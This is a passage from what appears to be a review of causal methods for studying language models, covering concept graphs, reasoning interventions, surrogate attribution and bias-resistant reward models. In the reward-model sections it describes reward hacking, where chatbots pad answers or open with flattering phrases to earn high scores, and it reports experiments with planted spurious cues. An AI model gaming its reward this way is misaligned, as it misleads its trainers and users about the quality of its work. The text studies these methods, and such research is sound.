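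But the pairing does affect how many answers flip. In the same row, separate runs give different answers 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54 per cent of the time, while runs with shared random numbers differ only 30 per cent of the time. Even if the two prompts were identical, separate runs would differ 48 per cent of the time. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports how the model drew its random numbers.

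Chatzi and colleagues also tested their method on bias. They had a Llama model invent people with details such as sex, occupation and income, then changed the sex and regenerated what followed. Most men changed to women had the same income or a lower one, and most women changed to men had the same income or a higher one, even though the original men and women had the same median income. This suggests that the model's choice of income depends on sex in a way that a simple comparison of the two groups would miss. However, removing the word "trusty" from the captain's story also changed what came after it. Holding the noise fixed removes chance differences between two runs but not the effects of incidental wording, so the bias experiment also needs a neutral edit for comparison.

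The same token can also mean different things under different prompts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which a model meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. We want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion, but in that scene option 2 is to confront the animal. Holding the sampling noise fixed favours option 2 again, even though the original choice was cautious and this one is reckless. The paper's method first classifies the action as cautious or brave, then carries that description over to the new scene. This gives a more sensible answer, but someone has to decide which description matters. Classifying actions by how loud they are, for example, could give a different result.

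### Behaviour and the computation behind it

A good prompt experiment explains a model's behaviour over a set of prompts. Suppose an auditor tests whether surnames affect a language model's assessments of loan applications. If replacing common surnames with foreign ones lowers the approval rate by 5 percentage points, and replacing them with rare local ones makes no difference, she has good evidence that a foreign surname lowers an applicant's chance of being approved by this model.

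The experiment doesn't show how the model arrives at its decisions. The model might infer the applicant's nationality and treat it as a risk, or it might associate the surname with poorer districts and base its decision on the district. Either process would produce the same 5-point difference. The auditor could try to distinguish them with more edits, such as adding an address in a wealthy district, but each result would still describe only responses to particular prompts. A model that ignores surnames when the application includes an address might still rely on them when it doesn't. Finding the internal steps that connect the surname to the decision requires interventions inside the network, such as activation patching.

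## Causal graphs and reward models learned from prompts and responses

A prompt experiment measures the effect of one edit. Some researchers want to learn a causal graph instead, leading from the prompt through concepts or reasoning steps to the response. Others use causal graphs to improve reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's responses during training, so that a response doesn't get a high score just for being long.

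A graph can fit the data well and still have its arrows the wrong way round, as in the example of rain and wet ground. The most direct check is to change the variable at the start of an arrow and see whether the variable at the end changes too. This takes little effort with a language model, but most of these graphs have passed only weaker tests.

### From concepts in a text to a prediction

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, try to draw a graph of how a finished language model classifies texts. The graph starts at the text, passes through concepts that people can name, and ends at the model's prediction. Their running example, made up for illustration, is a model that judges from a short description whether a papaya is tasty. The method has four phases:

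1. The model labels every text, and its labels replace the original ones, because the aim is to explain the model and not the fruit. It labels "Today I ate a bright orange, mushy papaya" as not tasty.
2. The model looks at small batches of labelled texts and proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, such as softness, colour and origin. For each text, it then records which classes each concept supports. Here softness supports "not tasty" and colour supports "tasty". With two classes, a concept survives only if it favours one of them in more than half of the texts. Origin fails because few texts mention it.
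3. The model rewrites the texts to produce new combinations of concepts. To make softness support "tasty", it changes "mushy" to "firm". The researchers keep the new text if the model agrees that softness now supports "tasty" and no more than one or two other concepts have changed. The next rewrite starts from the text they kept, and this continues for 11 rounds.
4. An algorithm for causal discovery draws a graph from the concepts and labels of the collected texts. In the papaya example, the graph links softness, colour and the verdict.

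The third phase is needed because ordinary texts cover few of the possible combinations. With three classes, a concept can support any of 2³ = 8 sets of classes, so five concepts have 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations.

The researchers applied the method to Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. The three tasks were to diagnose migraine, sinusitis or influenza from 1,448 artificial patient descriptions, to classify 2,096 film reviews as positive or negative, and to choose the better of two answers to a question from Reddit. Each Reddit question had its own graph.

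Nobody knows the true graphs, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested how well a variable's parents predict it. They trained a simple classifier to guess the model's label from the label's parents in the graph, and compared it with classifiers that used other sets of concepts. The table shows the percentage of labels each classifier guessed correctly.

| Model | Diagnosis: parents | Diagnosis: other sets | Reviews: parents | Reviews: other sets | Answers: parents | Answers: other sets |
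|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 67 | 61 | 80 | 77 | 79 | 74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67 | 59 | 84 | 78 | 83 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 56 | 80 | 75 | 64 | 62 |
| Chance | 33 | 33 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The parents predicted the label best in every comparison, but the comparison favours them. Each of the other sets lacks at least one parent, and many contain only one or two concepts. If the algorithm had simply drawn an arrow from every concept to the label, all the competing sets would have been smaller than the parents' set, and the parents would nearly always have predicted best. Even with this advantage, predictions from the parents were wrong for about a third of the models' own diagnoses. The simple classifier may explain some of these errors, but a user who relied on the graph to anticipate a diagnosis would often be wrong.

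The test also shows little about the direction of the arrows. Those at the label point towards it because the researchers set the algorithm to assume that the label has no effects. That assumption could be wrong, since the model might form an overall impression that the papaya is unpleasant and then report that its softness counts against it. This is a real risk because the model describes each concept by the verdict it supports.

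The rewritten texts could have been used to test the arrows much better. For example, the mushy and the firm papaya differ in little but softness, so comparing the model's verdicts on them would test the arrow from softness to the verdict. Instead, the researchers pool the texts and let the algorithm look for statistical patterns. Their rule for keeping rewrites may also hide some arrows. If changing one concept actually caused the model to judge three others differently, the researchers would discard the rewrites that showed it.

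They did carry out one intervention on the Reddit task, for a different purpose, by swapping the order of the two answers. This changed the model's choice in over 30 per cent of cases, so they presented every pair in both orders. Doing so balances the effect of position but leaves a known cause of the model's choices out of the graphs.

The graphs for Gemini and Qwen stopped changing as the number of rewritten texts grew, while those for gpt-oss kept changing slightly. Stability shows that more texts of the same kind wouldn't change the graph, but the graph could still be wrong. On the medical texts, all three models proposed fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, which were among the variables used to generate the descriptions. On film reviews, the only concept all three proposed was "enjoyment", which nearly restates a positive verdict. The researchers infer that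 the models reason differently about reviews, but they searched for concepts only once per model and concede that grouping the texts differently might have produced other concepts.

*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) instead takes its concepts from inside the model, using sparse autoencoders to find internal features and then learning a graph over them. On the paper's own measure of causal fidelity, the method averaged 5.65, compared with 3.38 for an existing tracing method and 1.03 for random choices. The paper still advises treating such graphs as partial evidence.

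### Values that change together

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned graph could predict the side effects of changing a model. They gave Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT a questionnaire about 17 values, such as resilience and avoiding uncertainty. To vary the answers, they assigned the models invented roles, each with a job and a personality type, and strengthened internal features one at a time. Combining 101 role settings with 25 features gave 2,525 sets of answers, and a standard causal discovery algorithm used these to draw a graph for each model.

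The researchers then used 25 new roles and different questions. Whenever a role or feature changed one value, they checked how often that value's descendants in the graph changed and how often the other values did. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a reference graph based on Schwartz's theory of human values. The table shows the percentage of cases in which values changed.

| Model and method | Learned graph: descendants | Learned graph: others | Reference graph: descendants | Reference graph: others |
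|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69 | 56 | 51 | 60 |
| Gemma, features | 57 | 51 | 43 | 53 |
| Llama, roles | 57 | 47 | 45 | 50 |
| Llama, features | 74 | 46 | 49 | 55 |

In the learned graphs, descendants changed more often than other values, so these graphs are of some use for anticipating side effects. The reference graph was misleading, because the values it marked as descendants changed less often than the rest.

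But this doesn't establish that one value influences another. Testing an arrow from resilience to sociability would require changing resilience alone. Kang and colleagues report that a role changed 14.6 of Gemma's values on average, while a feature changed 4.3. A role might make the model both more resilient and more sociable without either value affecting the other. This counts as a success in the test for an arrow between them, and often would whichever way the arrow pointed.

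### Instruction, thinking, reasoning and answer

Another approach is to start with a few variables that are easy to change separately. Reasoning models typically produce a long stretch of exploratory "thinking", then tidier reasoning steps, then an answer. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) treats the instruction, the thinking, the reasoning steps and the answer as four variables, and uses interventions to find which of the first three directly affect the answer.

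They replace the thinking or the reasoning steps with random ones, or add a misleading hint to the instruction, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Everything else before the answer stays the same. When DeepSeek-R1 multiplied three-digit numbers, it was right 99.0 per cent of the time without any intervention, 98.8 per cent with random thinking, 98.2 per cent with a misleading hint, and 65.2 per cent with random reasoning steps. The researchers express each effect as a share of the original accuracy, so the effect of the reasoning steps is

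(0.990 − 0.652) / 0.990 = 0.34

They draw an arrow if the effect is significant at the 1 per cent level in McNemar's test. The test uses only the questions whose result changed, to check whether chance could explain why more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In this case, only the reasoning steps get an arrow to the answer.

The results fall into four patterns. (For reasoning models, an effect of either the thinking or the reasoning steps counts as an effect of reasoning.)

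| Does the reasoning affect the answer? | Does the hint affect the answer? | Name | Interpretation by Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Causal chain | The model reasons its way to the answer |
| No | Yes | Common cause | The reasoning justifies an answer chosen already |
| Yes | Yes | Full connection | A mixture of the two |
| No | No | Isolation | The model has memorised the answer |

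Fu and colleagues treat the causal chain as ideal. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, followed it on five of six maths and logic tasks. Three distilled models, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, followed it on three. Models without a thinking stage followed it on zero to three. The fairest comparison is between QwQ-32B and a distilled Qwen model of the same size, which differ by only two tasks.

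The researchers used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and the number of ideal chains rose from one to four. The average effect of the reasoning steps hardly changed, falling from 61 to 59 per cent, so the improvement came from the model relying less on the hint. The hint's effect fell from 13.1 per cent to zero on a set of maths problems and from 11.2 to 1.5 per cent on a logic test. In the third new ideal chain, it fell only from 3.1 to 1.9 per cent, just enough to lose statistical significance. On addition, however, the hint's effect rose from 7.2 to 20.4 per cent.

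Counting chains hides such differences because it records each effect only as present or absent. The count also depends on the number of questions in each test, so a missing arrow may only mean that the test was too small. Before this training, a 3.8 per cent effect on a test with 204 questions didn't produce an arrow, while a 3.1 per cent effect on a test with 600 questions did.

Maths problems with irrelevant numbers added provide better evidence for the value of reinforcement learning. The added numbers reduced the small Qwen model's accuracy by 39 per cent before training and by about 17 per cent afterwards. In another comparison, a distilled model did better on the ordinary problems than a model trained on the same data by reinforcement learning, but worse on those with irrelevant numbers.

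This graph has the firmest support in the group because its arrows come from interventions. But the researchers tested only the arrows into the answer and assumed the earlier ones, from the instruction to the thinking and from the thinking to the reasoning steps. Changing one variable at a time can also miss an effect, as it can when researchers patch a single component of a network. If the thinking and the reasoning steps both contain the solution, DeepSeek-R1 can still get it from one when the other is scrambled. Scrambling both would show how much the answer depends on either.

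*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests the links between steps in models that reason with internal vectors instead of words. It alters the vector at one step, measures the change at a later step, and builds a graph from the strengths of these effects.

### A surrogate that scores each sentence

Most commercial models are available only through an interface that takes a prompt and returns a response. In *Interpreting Black-Box Large Language Models with Sentence-Level Energy Landscapes*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues train a surrogate network to imitate how such a model connects prompts and responses. They then use it to judge which sentences of a prompt led to a given sentence of the response.

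Their surrogate is an energy-based model. It assigns one number, the energy E, to a prompt and response together, and a low energy means that the two fit. The researchers trained it on 20,000 questions with answers by GPT-4o mini. For a real pair (x, y), training reduces

L = −log [h(x, y) / (h(x, y) + Σ h(x′, y′))], where h = exp(−E/τ)

The sum runs over false pairs, and τ is a constant. Some false pairs combine part of a prompt with part of the response to a different prompt, and others contain an answer written by a person or by the older model GPT-2. The loss is small when the real pair has much lower energy than the false ones.

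A further network then learns to select prompt sentences. For a target sentence in the response, it tries to maximise

E(unselected sentences, target) − E(selected sentences, target)

Suppose someone asks for holiday ideas, mentions warm weather and a flexible budget, and the response suggests a beach. If the weather sentence has an invented energy of 1 and the budget sentence has 4, selecting the weather gives 4 − 1 = 3 and selecting the budget gives 1 − 4 = −3, so the network selects the weather.

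Rezaee and colleagues checked the selections by intervening on the prompts of the real model, GPT-4o mini. They sent it only the selected sentences, then only the others, and measured how similar each new response was to the target sentence. A good selection gives high similarity in the first case and low similarity in the second.

| How the sentences were selected | Similarity with only these sentences | Similarity without them | Difference |
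|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, which masks sentences at random many times | 0.439 | 0.194 | 0.245 |
| Surrogate | 0.409 | 0.214 | 0.195 |
| Asking GPT-4o mini | 0.407 | 0.215 | 0.192 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 0.409 | 0.235 | 0.175 |
| At random | 0.231 | 0.377 | −0.146 |

The surrogate clearly finds sentences that matter, but it is hardly better than asking GPT-4o mini which sentences influenced its response. LIME, an older method that experiments on the model for every new prompt, does best. However, LIME needs about 50 queries per prompt, so after about 400 prompts it has used more queries than the 20,000 needed to train the surrogate.

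A surrogate's account can differ from the model's own processing because the surrogate learns which sentences belong together, and it can often do this by topic alone. In one case, a user wrote the heading "fuel octane" and then asked what would happen if they put a certain fuel in their car. The surrogate's method attributed a sentence in the answer entirely to the heading, while GPT-4o and Gemini attributed it mostly to the question. The surrogate also learns mainly from unaltered prompts, though an optional step adds responses to shortened ones. As with the mouth and eye networks, whose outputs matched on every ordinary photograph, a surrogate's outputs can match its target's on ordinary prompts and differ on edited ones.

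Deleting sentences is a way to test for this second problem, but it can't show the steps inside the model. Rezaee and colleagues accept that their results confirm "behavioral simulation rather than mechanistic alignment".

### Reward models that ignore length

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Usually the scores r₁ and r₂ determine the probability that people prefer the first response:

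P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If people tend to choose long responses, the reward model may learn to reward length instead of quality. A chatbot trained to earn high scores will then pad its answers. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, draw a causal graph of the problem with these two paths:

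length → prompt and response → true quality → person's choice

length → person's choice

They want a reward that wouldn't change if the same response had been longer or shorter. Training for this directly would require pairs of responses that differ only in length, which they consider very hard to produce. According to their graph, however, such a reward must be statistically independent of length, and ordinary data are enough to check that. They sort the responses into groups by length and add a penalty to the usual loss:

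total loss = preference loss + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

P_m is the distribution of scores (or of the internal values behind them) in length group m. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. The sum runs over all pairs of groups, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers also try a conditional version that applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses, so scores can still differ between long and short responses if people prefer one more often.

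Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence doesn't guarantee the property they want. Suppose a reward model gives long maths answers +1 and short ones −1, but does the reverse for casual conversation. If half of the long responses and half of the short ones are about maths, then half of each group scores +1 and half scores −1. The penalty is zero, yet changing any response from long to short, or from short to long, would reverse its score.

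The penalty can also do harm if the causal graph is wrong. If careful writers produce longer and better answers, a reward for quality alone would correlate with length, and the penalty would teach the model to undervalue those answers. The researchers drew the graph themselves instead of learning it from data, so a low penalty is not evidence that the graph is right.

Their most convincing test used a false clue that they had planted themselves, so they knew the reward model should ignore it. In the training data, 80 per cent of preferred responses and 20 per cent of rejected ones began with "Yes, you are right." After training with an ordinary reward model, the chatbot used this phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 93 per cent of test prompts. The figure was 63 per cent with the penalty and 20 per cent with the conditional version.

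The method also reduced discrimination in a test that varies the age, race and gender of people in otherwise identical questions. The unconditional penalty lowered the average discrimination score from 0.121 to 0.058. Results on film reviews were mixed. The conditional penalty cut the bias linked to mentions of acting from 21 to 8 points, but accuracy on reviews that didn't mention acting fell from 76 to 55 per cent, close to guessing. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy to 90 per cent but left a bias of 13 points.

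For length, chatbots trained with the penalty generally won more comparisons than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a simple deduction for long answers. With stronger penalties, the reward model also ranked shorter responses higher. But these responses also differed in content, so the ranking doesn't show how changing length alone would affect the score.

### Separating the causes without naming them

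The penalty works only for a bias that someone has thought of. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts to try to avoid this limitation. One part is meant to contain the causes of people's preferences, and the other everything else, such as length and flattery. In the paper's causal graph, an ordinary reward depends on both parts. The method computes the reward from the "causal" part alone, which removes the arrow from the other part to the reward.

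Training separates the two parts by rewarding the causal part for predicting people's choices and penalising it for carrying more information than necessary. An additional network learns to predict the choices from the other part, and training changes that part to make those predictions less accurate. A decoder must still be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together, which prevents the model from discarding information.

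The table compares this method with an ordinary reward model and the better of two other recent methods. The first four rows show the percentage of recorded preferences that the reward model agreed with, and the last two show the percentage of maths problems that a language model trained with it solved.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | Best other method | Factored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, maths | 67.9 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
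| Preferences, unfamiliar maths tests | 83.0 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Preferences, conversation | 70.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Preferences, unfamiliar conversation tests | 59.7 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Correct solutions, maths | 67.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Correct solutions, unfamiliar maths tests | 83.1 | 88.5 | 89.6 |

These gains are consistent but modest, and they don't show that the model has found causes. It also isn't clear why the design should move length into the non-causal part. If people prefer long responses, length helps to predict their choices, so training pushes it out of the non-causal part, which must not predict those choices, and favors keeping it in the causal part, which must. "Causal" here means something close to "predictive", because preference data alone can't distinguish a feature that people ought to value from one that merely sways them.

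The method nevertheless did well when Yang and colleagues added a misleading cue, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", to 80 per cent of preferred and 20 per cent of rejected training responses. In the test data, they added it equally often to both. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data, while the factored model's was only 1.7 points lower. On unfamiliar conversation tests, the losses were 5.8 and 1.1 points respectively. This is a real intervention, and the factored model did well even though nobody had specified which phrase it should ignore. It is unclear which part of the design produced this result.

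The evidence on length is weaker. The factored model's average score was almost the same for short and long maths solutions, while the other models tended to score long ones lower. But long solutions may come from harder problems, so equal averages don't show that length has no effect. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) gives a theoretical basis for separating preferences from bias in a similar way, and reports more robust reward models on synthetic and text data.

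A direct test would be to have a language model shorten a few hundred responses without changing their content, then compare the rewards for the original and shortened versions. As with edited prompts, the baseline would be neutral paraphrases of the same length.
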